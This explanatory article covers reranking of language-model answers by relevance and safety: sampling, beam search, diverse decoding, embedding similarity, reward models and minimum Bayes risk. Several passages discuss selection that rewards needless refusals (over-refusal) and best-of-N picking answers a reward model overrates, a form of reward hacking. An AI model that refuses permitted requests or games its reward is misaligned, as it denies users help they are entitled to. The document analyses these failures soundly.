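# Reranking generated answers by relevance and safety

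## How reranking chooses one answer from many

A language model can write many different answers to the same question, and the first may be neither the most useful nor the safest. A reranking system generates several complete answers to one prompt, scores each one with separate programs, and shows the user the top-ranked one. In the systems described here, the scores measure how well an answer does what the user asked and how likely it is to be harmless. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a consumer product that does this. The model drafts several versions of a response, every draft goes through a safety check, and the app ranks the remaining drafts by quality and presents the best. Google's help page *Use Gemini Apps* says that users can also open the other drafts for some prompts.

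Terminology varies across the field, so this section uses the following definitions. The base model is the language model that generates the texts. A candidate is one complete text it generates for a prompt. The candidate pool is all the candidates for one prompt, and N is the number of candidates in the pool. A scorer is any model or formula that assigns a number to a candidate. Strictly, reranking means ordering the candidates by a score other than the base model's own probability and returning the top one.

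### Why one prompt yields different texts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model returns a probability for every word that might follow. In the book's simplified example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To produce a text, the system picks a word, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer string, repeating this until it picks a marker that ends the text.

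Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so every run produces the same text and there is nothing to rerank. Random sampling instead draws each word according to its probability. With the four probabilities above, two runs pick different first words about two times in three. Because every later probability depends on the words already chosen, the texts then tend to diverge further. They differ less when one word has nearly all the probability at each step. For example, a hundred candidate answers to a question about the capital of France will mostly agree.

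Temperature is the usual control over this spread. The model computes a raw score for each word, and the system divides those scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the same four words, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

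Unrestricted sampling, however, picks odd words often enough to spoil sentences. Each odd word is improbable, but a vocabulary contains so many that their combined probability is significant. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, gives the example "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel". Two common remedies limit which words can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to p, often 0.9.

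Beam search produces several texts without random sampling. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, say five, extends each with every possible next word, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and keeps the five most probable results for the next round. This guards against committing too early to one word, as greedy decoding does. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the best continuation of the first has a probability of only 0.3 and the best continuation of the second has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first word and ends up with a two-word string of probability 0.18, while beam search keeps both openings and finds the string with probability 0.36. A scorer can then rerank the finished texts. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) derives mathematical results for reranking under a safety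 filter, but these hold for independent samples and exclude beam search, whose texts are not independent.

### Comparing texts by meaning

Many scorers need to tell whether two texts mean roughly the same thing, even when they share few words. For this they use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a specially trained model computes from a text. The training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. If one pictures each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

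cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the arrows' lengths, so only their directions count. Arrows pointing the same way score 1, arrows at a right angle score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Reranking systems usually use this cosine to measure semantic similarity, which is how close two texts are in meaning. It doesn't measure whether either text is true, so a false sentence and its paraphrase will have a cosine near 1.

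### The procedure in four steps

1. Generate. The base model produces N candidates for the prompt, by random sampling or by beam search.
2. Score for relevance. A scorer estimates how well each candidate does what the prompt asked.
3. Score for safety. Another scorer estimates how harmless each candidate is, with higher numbers for safer texts.
4. Select. A rule turns the scores into one choice, and the system returns that candidate unaltered.

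The best-studied version of the procedure is simpler still, because it has a single scorer. Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score:

ŷ = arg max r(x, yᵢ), over i = 1, …, N

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th candidate, and r(x, yᵢ) is the scorer's rating of that candidate as a response to x. "Arg max" selects the candidate with the highest score, and ŷ is the text the user sees. The scorer is usually a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. With N = 1, the user gets an ordinary sample from the base model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the method is widely used in practice even though theorists have recently called it suboptimal.

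The formula takes one number per candidate, but scoring for both relevance and safety produces two. The fourth step therefore needs a rule for combining them, such as a weighted sum or a minimum safety score that a candidate must reach to be eligible.

### Rewriting a text and answering a user

Relevance means different things in the two tasks for which people rerank, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the other.

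A rewriting system has to remove the abuse from a text while keeping its meaning. For example, a good rewrite of "The idiots at the council have shut the library again, two weeks before the exams" drops "idiots" but keeps the council, the repeated closure and the exams. "The library is closed" is polite but loses most of the complaint. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark of such rewriting in nine languages, therefore measures content similarity, which penalizes a rewrite for dropping important details or changing the original meaning.

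Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use this kind of reranking to clean texts that other models will train on. For each toxic text, they sample rewrites at several temperatures. The public classifier Detoxify gives each rewrite a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they use an embedding model to compute its cosine similarity to the original. They keep the rewrite with the highest weighted sum of non-toxicity and similarity. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a system for Tatar that ranks its candidates on the same two qualities. Its developers do this because a single attempt may leave in some of the abuse or cut so much that the meaning changes.

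An answer to a user is harder to score because there is no original text to compare it with. Systems for this task therefore tend to measure relevance with a reward model. Similarity to the prompt would be a poor measure, since a candidate that merely repeated the question would score almost perfectly. In the procedure that Wachi and colleagues analyse, the system samples N responses, discards those whose safety score falls below a threshold, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If no response passes, it returns nothing.

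Relevance and safety also conflict to different degrees in the two tasks. A skilful rewrite can usually remove the abuse from a text and keep its content, so it can do well on both scores, though some insults have no other content to keep. When a user asks a question, what they ask for may itself be harmful, and then a candidate answer can improve on one score only by doing worse on the other.

### Two candidates for one question

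In a milder case, suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked kitchen drain, and there are two candidate answers. The first names a strong chemical cleaner, explains how much to pour and how long to wait, and describes how to open the pipe under the sink if that fails. It doesn't warn against combining the cleaner with other products. The second suggests a plunger and, if that fails, a plumber. Suppose the relevance scorer gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.5, and the safety scorer gives them 0.6 and 0.98.

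Ranking by relevance alone would return the fuller answer, while ranking by safety alone would return the thinner one. If the two scores count equally, the fuller answer averages 0.75 and the thinner one 0.74, so a tiny error in either scorer could reverse the result. The user sees only the winning answer, not the scores. If the pool had contained an outright refusal, it might well have had the highest safety score.

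A careful person would write the fuller answer and add the warning. Reranking cannot move a sentence from one candidate to another or add a missing one, so unless the base model happened to generate that answer in one of its runs, the user gets one of the two flawed texts. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), a study of adapting language models to individual users' tolerance for toxic language, describes reranking as auditable but limited by the candidate pool.

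### Why people rerank, and what it costs

The main attraction of best-of-N is that it needs no further training of the language model, so a developer can add it to almost any model. The better-known way to use a reward model is to train the language model against it, which changes the language model's weights (its internal numbers). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-N as a method that "uses the reward model as a reranker rather than as a training objective".

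Reranking also needs only the model's outputs. Many companies can use a language model only through another firm's interface, where they can send prompts and receive text but cannot inspect or change the weights. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use drivers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant built on someone else's model. The manufacturer cannot retrain the assistant, but it can request several answers and choose among them.

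The scorers are separate and replaceable. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) point out that when human preferences change, a method that trains preferences into the language model has to retrain it, which is the most resource-intensive part of the process, whereas best-of-N needs only a new reward model. They also cite several earlier studies in which best-of-N did better than methods that train the model. The scoring target can also differ from user to user. The system in *Beyond a Global Norm* uses the same base model for everybody, scores each candidate on six categories of toxicity, and picks the one whose profile is closest to what a particular user tolerates. However, a new scorer may use its scale differently, and a weight or threshold that suited the old scorer may then select quite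 different texts.

Reranking requires generating and scoring N candidates for every prompt. To rewrite one sentence, the Tatar system generates 60 candidates from each of three variants of its model, then scores all 180 for neutrality and similarity. Jinnai and colleagues sample up to 128 responses per instruction. Training takes a lot of computation once but adds none to later answers, while reranking adds computation to every answer, so which method uses less depends partly on how many questions the system will handle. Generating the candidates in parallel can keep the wait short, but it does not reduce the computation. A chatbot that normally displays its answer word by word cannot show the first word until the scorers have finished with the complete texts.

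Whether best-of-N selection is worth the resources it uses depends on the expected helpfulness and expected harm of the answer it selects. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) plots both for two small base models as the weight on harm increases. In that experiment, trained models estimate both quantities, and such estimates can be wrong. Does choosing by a safety score reduce the harm in the answers people actually receive, and do those answers still tell people what they asked to know?

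## Generating candidates that include a safe and relevant answer

Reranking can only return one of the candidates it is given, so a better scorer will not help if every candidate is harmful or irrelevant. A developer therefore needs to know how often the candidates include a safe and relevant answer.

### The chance that the pool contains a good answer

Call a candidate acceptable if it is both safe and relevant, and let p be the probability that a single sample for a given prompt is acceptable. The sample then fails with probability 1 − p. Because the samples are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives:

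P(at least one acceptable candidate) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate independently has a probability p of being both safe and relevant, a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one such answer. When p is 0.2, the chance is 59% with 4 candidates, 83% with 8 and 97% with 16. For a 95% chance, a system needs 14 candidates when p is 0.2, 59 when p is 0.05 and 299 when p is 0.01.

These figures hold for one prompt, and an average over many prompts can be misleading. Suppose a developer finds that p averages 0.2 and expects 16 candidates to include an acceptable one 97% of the time. If half the prompts have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.2. Sixteen candidates will almost always include an acceptable one for the first half but never for the second, so the success rate will be about 50%, however many more candidates the developer generates.

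When no answer could harmlessly supply what a user asks for, p depends on how the developer defines an acceptable answer. It may be close to 1 if a clear refusal counts, and could realistically be zero if not.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same formula for repeated attempts at mathematical problems. On each problem, failures became exponentially rarer with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems improved much more slowly. A small share of problems had a success probability p near zero and stayed unsolved long after the rest. A hundred samples will usually not distinguish a p of 0.001 from zero, so Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the spread of p across problems and calculate the average from the curve.

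A pool that contains a good answer is useful only if the scorers can find it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On a benchmark of real software faults, coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250, and automatic tests could identify the working repairs. Where no automatic tests existed, choosing by majority vote or by reward model stopped improving after several hundred samples. No automatic test can establish that advice about drain cleaner is safe, so for a chatbot coverage is an upper limit on how often the scorers can select a good answer. A larger pool can also lead an imperfect scorer to a worse choice.

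### Ways to fill the pool

The simplest way to generate candidates is to sample N times at one temperature, but the samples can be very similar. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes how pressing a "regenerate" button ten times often produces the same idea in different words, because independent sampling does nothing to discourage repetition. Models trained by reinforcement learning are particularly prone to this. A higher temperature increases variety but makes the texts less coherent.

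*Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) measured this trade-off with human raters. A small model trained on film subtitles wrote ten replies to each of 100 lines of film dialogue, and the raters judged whether each reply was fluent and whether it was adequate. The first two columns below give the shares of replies that passed each test. The third is the number of different word pairs in the ten replies divided by their total number of words, so a higher figure means more variety.

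| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.399 | 0.80 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.303 | 0.87 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0, ten likeliest words only | 0.745 | 0.418 | 0.80 |
| Beam search | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.45 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.923 | 0.599 | 0.37 |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the replies slightly more varied but much less fluent, and more of them strayed from the line they were meant to answer. Restricting the choice to the ten most likely words reversed most of this decline. Current models write far better than this one, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

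Sampling at several temperatures reduces the harm from choosing a bad one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on mathematics, programming and social reasoning, using 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures plus one greedy answer. Compared with 1,024 samples at a single temperature, combining the temperatures raised the share of solved problems by an average of 7.3 percentage points, but used about twelve times as many samples. However, in one test on competition mathematics, increasing the number of samples at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no additional problems, while mixing temperatures did.

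The evidence for individual problems is weaker. In one case the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about one time in seven. Wu and colleagues also found the benefit only in very large pools. With few samples, using several temperatures made little difference, so mixing them would probably add little in a system that generates 16 candidates. They did not test the safety of the answers.

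Beam search gives fluent candidates that are often nearly identical. In an example from Ippolito and colleagues, beam search captioned a photograph "A bus is stopped at a bus stop" and "A bus is parked at a bus stop", while random sampling also produced captions about a man standing by a bus and a bus leaving a station. Beam search did best on adequacy in the table, but ten near-copies are little better than one candidate for reranking, because if the first contains an insult, the others probably do too.

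Beam search can also fill the candidate pool with toxic text. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured the toxicity of stories and continuations from two older models, GPT-2 and CTRL. On ordinary story prompts, toxic words were mostly among the improbable ones, so a lower temperature made the output less toxic. On toxic prompts, toxic words were among the most probable, so a lower temperature made the output more toxic. Beam search also raised toxicity significantly on these prompts, especially with wider beams. A modern chatbot trained to refuse may behave differently, because a refusal is often its most probable response to a harmful request.

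Diverse beam search tries to make the candidates differ. It divides the beams into groups and processes them in turn, and at each step it lowers the scores of words that earlier groups have already chosen. For example, a system translating "a stocky girl" into Spanish might give a word meaning "stupid" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "robusta" 0.3, so the first group chooses the wrong word. Beam search adds up the logarithms of probabilities, which are −0.51 and −1.20 here. If the penalty for repeating a word is 0.8, the wrong word's score drops to −1.31 for the second group, which therefore chooses "robusta".

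*Diverse Beam Search* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it takes about as long as ordinary beam search and did better in all the paper's experiments. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) notes that the method must compute its penalties one after another, since each depends on the groups before it. In the film-dialogue test, diverse beam search produced slightly less varied answers than ordinary beam search, so the penalty does not guarantee a more varied pool. The usual penalty, also described in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), compares words and ignores meaning, so it would count two paraphrases of the same dangerous instruction as different. Diversity methods of this kind can also cause incoherence or sudden changes of topic, according to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*.

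Another approach is to generate a large pool of candidates and keep a varied subset. Ippolito and colleagues generated 100 candidates, grouped them by embedding and kept ten from different groups. This avoids running a compute-heavy scorer on near-duplicates, but it cannot add an acceptable candidate and might discard the only one.

### When the right wording is missing from the beam

In machine translation, the pool of candidates can lack the right answer. Translation systems sometimes add an insult or obscenity that is not in the source text, an error known as added toxicity. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) gives the example of "a stinky guy", which Meta's NLLB model translated as a French expletive.

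Their method checks the translation while the model is writing it. If a classifier finds toxicity, the method slightly adjusts the model's attention values, which determine how it uses earlier text, and then rescores the five partial translations (beams). The adjustment balances lower toxicity against staying close to the model's original predictions. It reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages.

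García Gilabert and colleagues note as a limitation that the correct translation is usually missing from the beam. They give no figure, but their examples are consistent with this. In one, "a shaggy veteran" became "a veteran" in Catalan because the system had found no clean word for "shaggy". They report that the method keeps 99.5% of translation quality, but they measured this on ordinary sentences where the original system added almost no toxicity. On the sentences that needed correcting, in six languages, the cosine similarity between source and translation fell by 4.6% or 5.8%, depending on the classifier.

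A later method, MinTox, searches again instead of relying on the existing beams. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe these steps:

1. Translate the sentence normally and check the translation against a list of toxic words.
2. If it contains one, check the source sentence too. If the source is also toxic, keep the translation, since a faithful translation of an insult should be insulting.
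3. If only the translation is toxic, ban the offending words and run the beam search again.

On a set of sentences about many kinds of people, MinTox reduced the share of translations containing a listed word from 0.407% to 0.030%, while ReSeTOX reduced it to 0.232%. The comparison somewhat favours MinTox, because MinTox chooses which words to ban from the same list that is used to measure the result. A manual check of Spanish translations of speech is more convincing. It found that 826 of the translations flagged by the list were actually toxic, and that 76 were still toxic after MinTox, including 17 that the list no longer caught.

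Banning a word does not ensure that the model finds a better one. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that the second search sometimes produced the correct translation and sometimes a related or milder word. In other cases it deleted the description or produced nonsense, as when "a hearing-impaired girl" became a Catalan phrase containing the word "herring". At worst, it produced another insult that was not on the list. Some banned words reappeared because the ban covered only one way of splitting each word into tokens, and the model built them from other tokens.

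Banning words works for insults because the harm lies in particular words. It would do little to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, because dangerous instructions can consist entirely of ordinary words.

### Dropping weak candidates early

When acceptable answers are rare, the pool has to be large, but memory limits how many answers can be generated at once. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could complete 120 answers at once on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs these models. To generate more answers than memory allows, the developer must use more chips or make the user wait for several batches.

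Speculative rejection can start with a much larger batch, perhaps 5,000 texts, because unfinished texts need less memory. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished texts and the system abandons the lowest-scoring fraction, for instance half. It continues generating the rest, repeating this step whenever memory nearly fills again, and returns the finished text with the highest reward.

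The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. In one example, a user asks how to break into someone's bank account. An answer that opened with a warning scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 when complete, while one that opened by describing hackers' methods scored −1.88 and then −0.50. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the method achieved rewards on one GPU that ordinary best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The gain was smaller for the version of the model trained to follow instructions, whose shorter answers left fewer opportunities to drop any before they were complete.

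Sun and colleagues acknowledge that early scores predict final scores better on some prompts than on others. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) notes a further limitation, that the method never resumes a text it has abandoned. The experiments also used a single reward score, with no separate check for safety. Safety may be harder to judge early, because an answer can begin harmlessly and give the dangerous detail in its last paragraph. An early check could also discard an answer that names a hazard before explaining the precautions. A system that drops candidates early should still check the finished ones.

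*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) proves that the risk of dropping the best candidate early shrinks exponentially as the gap between its expected early score and the others' grows relative to the noise. The proof assumes that, on average, early scores rank the candidates in the same order as final scores. On a set of mathematics questions, dropping candidates early was about as accurate as full beam search and used far less computation.

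*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) uses a stricter rule for step-by-step reasoning. If the system will keep only the best k candidates at each step, it drops a candidate as soon as k others have higher scores. This saves less work but doesn't require guessing how an unfinished text will turn out. A reranker with a minimum safety score can similarly save work by skipping relevance scoring for candidates that fail the safety check.

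### When no candidate is acceptable

Whether it is worth generating a second pool after the first one fails depends on why it failed. Suppose again that half the prompts have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0, and that the scorers make no mistakes. Before the system generates anything, there is a 50% chance that a prompt has p = 0. That chance rises to 89% after four unacceptable candidates and 98% after eight. A second pool with the same settings would then almost certainly fail too, so it makes more sense to change the prompt, the temperature or the base model.

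A system can also generate candidates one at a time and stop when another is no longer worth the computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) shows that typical reward scores vary dramatically between prompts, so it sets each prompt's target at the reward that only the top 1% of the model's answers to that prompt would reach. Such a relative target suits relevance better than safety, because the safest 1% of answers to a harmful request may still be harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies another reason to stop, which is that further samples can make the selected answer worse.

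The second option is to rewrite the answer. MinTox does this by rerunning its search with the toxic words banned. A chatbot could instead ask a language model to repair its best candidate. In the blocked drain example, the model could add the missing warning about mixing cleaners to the fuller answer. This goes beyond reranking, and both scorers need to check the repaired text because a repair can introduce new faults, as the Catalan translations show.

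The remaining option is abstention, which means returning a fixed message or nothing at all. The procedure that Wachi and colleagues analyse returns nothing. Abstention may be the right result for a request that cannot be answered harmlessly. For the drain question it would be over-refusal, which means declining a request that the system could have answered harmlessly. Whether abstention is acceptable also depends on the task. A developer cleaning a million training texts can discard a few hundred, but someone who wants a letter translated needs that particular translation.

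## Scoring relevance, by semantic similarity and by other means

Once a system has a pool of candidates, it has to estimate how well each one does what the user asked. The estimate that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity between the candidate's embedding and that of the source, the prompt or the rest of the pool. It measures something different in each case.

### Three texts to compare a candidate with

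A rewriting system compares each candidate with the source text to check that it keeps the meaning. Cosine similarity comes close to measuring what this task needs, but the abuse is part of the source's meaning, so removing it can lower the score. An unchanged copy of the complaint about the library, including "idiots", has a cosine of 1, which no clean rewrite can exceed. A rewrite that replaces "idiots" with "clowns" will probably also score higher than one that drops the insult. A system should therefore use similarity to the source only alongside a separate measure of toxicity, as Shao and colleagues do.

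For an answer to a question, the simplest text to compare with is the prompt. The cosine then measures whether the candidate is on the same topic, which it can be without answering anything. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get rid of a wasps' nest in my loft?" and the pool contains these candidates:

- "You want to know how to get rid of a wasps' nest in your loft."
- "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get rid of a wasps' nest in your loft."
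- "Wait until dusk, cover your skin and puff insecticide powder into the entrance."

The repeated question and the refusal contain almost every word of the prompt, so both would probably score above the only candidate that helps. The refusal would also score high on safety, so a system that combined the two scores could decline ordinary requests.

Some embedding models process questions and documents differently, so that a question's embedding is close to those of texts that answer it. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses this feature to match survey responses to points on a rating scale. It should also reduce the advantage an answer gains by repeating the question, but embedding models are still worse than language models at finding the text that answers a query. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares the two kinds of model. The highest-ranked embedding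 model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten tests of semantic similarity (88.7 against 88.5) but scored lower on six retrieval tests (56.0 against 64.5).

Comparing each candidate with the rest of the pool measures agreement and requires no source text or reward model. If nine candidates give one answer and the tenth gives another, the tenth is more likely to be wrong. This holds only if the base model gives the correct answer more often than it makes any particular mistake.

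### Negation and shared words

All three comparisons depend on what embeddings capture, which is mostly topic. Researchers test embedding models on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity, and the rating scale depends largely on topic. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, sentences on different topics score 0, roughly equivalent sentences that differ in something important score 0.6, and completely equivalent sentences score 1. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) points out that this scale leaves out negation.

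Cao used nine embedding models to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 for similarity and with a simple negation. Eight models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. One model scored the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. This headline is an unusually bad case, since across all sentence pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

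Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, found the same weakness in all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used embedding model. It rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). The problem also affects answer scoring. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer and its negation had the second-highest cosine similarity in the comparison. A reranker that relied on such scores could hardly distinguish "Never mix bleach with drain cleaner" from the same sentence without "never".

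These tests may exaggerate how badly embeddings handle negation itself. A negated sentence usually repeats nearly every word of the original, while a paraphrase uses different ones. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of systems that accept or reject texts by their cosine similarity, found that the share of words two texts have in common averaged 0.715 for reversals made with a minimal edit and 0.062 for faithful restatements. When the audit held this overlap constant, the reversals scored no higher than the restatements, or scored lower. Shared words therefore seem to explain much of the effect. The problem remains for a reranker, because real candidates differ in how many words they share with the text they are compared with.

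Truong and colleagues reduced the problem by training all-mpnet-base-v2 further on 248,000 examples, each pairing a sentence with a hedged version and a negated one. The cosine for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39, and the one for "no doubt" rose to 0.85. On a retrieval test built around negation, the model ranked both documents correctly for 41% of query pairs, up from 8%, where guessing would give 25%. However, its average score on ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

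Language models that read both texts together can also be misled by shared words. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on document retrieval, where a system ranks existing passages instead of generated answers. It compared them with BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. On real search-engine questions, GPT-4o put a correct passage first 85% of the time, against 46% for BM25. On fact-checked claims with evidence from the web, the best rerankers reached 73% and BM25 66%. All six rerankers agreed more with BM25's ranking of the evidence for those claims than with the correct labels. They tended to fail when the relevant passage shared few words with the query and an irrelevant one shared many. A prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's result on these claims to 83%,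 so the original prompt caused some of its errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

Cosines can also be hard to use because they vary little. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, cosines between related texts typically span only 0.05 to 0.10, even when the texts express opposite sentiments. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), every language model's answers had an average cosine above 0.99 with the reference answers, but scored only 51% to 53% on another measure of semantic similarity. The narrow range doesn't matter when a system ranks by cosine alone, because only the order counts. But when the system adds the cosine to another score, a gap of 0.02 between a good answer and a bad one has little effect unless the cosine has a large weight.

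### Reward models as relevance scorers

A reward model reads the prompt and the candidate together, so it can learn that people dislike a repeated question or a needless refusal. Its training usually relies on this formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than another answer, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning, and adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

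People's preferences between answers depend on tone, length and accuracy as well as relevance. If the people who compared the answers also considered harmlessness, a system that adds a safety score to a reward learned from their comparisons would count safety twice.

Reward models also disagree considerably. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared five reward models' rankings of answers with those of Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model that agrees well with human preferences on a standard test. The rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.34 to 0.75 on ordinary requests for help and from 0.09 to 0.60 on prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers also tends to select answers the reward model has overrated, which gives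 developers a reason to look for a second signal.

### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Agreement within the pool can provide that signal. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the whole pool:

ŷ = arg max (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ), over i = 1, …, N

Here u(yᵢ, yⱼ) is the similarity of candidate i to candidate j. The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected loss. When the right answer is unknown, a sensible choice is one whose loss would be small whichever answer turned out to be right. Ideally, the average would be over the distribution of answers that people would write. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) explains that this distribution is unknown, so the method uses the model's own distribution instead.

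Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Candidate A is "About a week", B is "Up to seven days if you leave them in their shells", and C is "You can store them for a month". Suppose an embedding model gives these similarities:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

MBR returns A, the most central of the three. Each candidate's similarity to itself adds the same amount to every average, so it doesn't affect the ranking. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) leaves out this self-comparison.

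A system could look for the base model's most probable text instead of using MBR, but *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) cites studies showing that a text's probability doesn't reliably match what people prefer. Probability also belongs to one exact wording. A model might give the answer "a week" in fifty different wordings, each with a low probability, and MBR counts them as support for one another.

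The similarity measure determines what counts as agreement. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, MBR becomes majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes. That works for arithmetic but not for advice, where no two candidates are likely to match word for word. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* uses a language model as a judge to score each candidate, using each of the others as a reference. A judge may notice a missing "not", but 30 candidates would need 870 judgements. With cosine similarity, the system can scale every embedding to length 1, average them, and compare each candidate with that average, which gives the same ranking with N comparisons instead of N².

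Like any reranker, MBR can only choose from the candidates in the pool. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit for answers with a known structure by computing the best response from all the samples, even if none of them contains it. This works for numerical estimates, which can be averaged, but there is no comparable way to average paragraphs of advice.

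### Adding agreement to a reward

MBR-BoN, the method that Jinnai and colleagues developed, adds agreement to the score from a reward model:

ŷ = arg max [ r(x, yᵢ) + (β/N) Σⱼ cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) ], over i = 1, …, N

β sets the weight given to agreement. When β is zero, the method is ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR. In the egg example, suppose the reward model gives A 0.60, B 0.55 and C 0.70. Best-of-N returns C, the month-long storage advice. C's reward is 0.10 higher than A's, but its average similarity is 0.10 lower, so the method returns A when β is greater than 1.

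*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the work, derives the similarity term from the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how far a selection rule departs from the base model. This measure is also called the earth mover's distance: if each probability distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. A reranker puts all the earth on one candidate, while the pool spreads it evenly over N samples. The only way to turn the first pile into the second is to carry 1/N of the earth to each sample. If the length of each trip is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the candidate and that sample, the total work is 1 minus the average cosine similarity. Choosing a candidate with a high average similarity therefore keeps the result close to what the base model typically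 writes.

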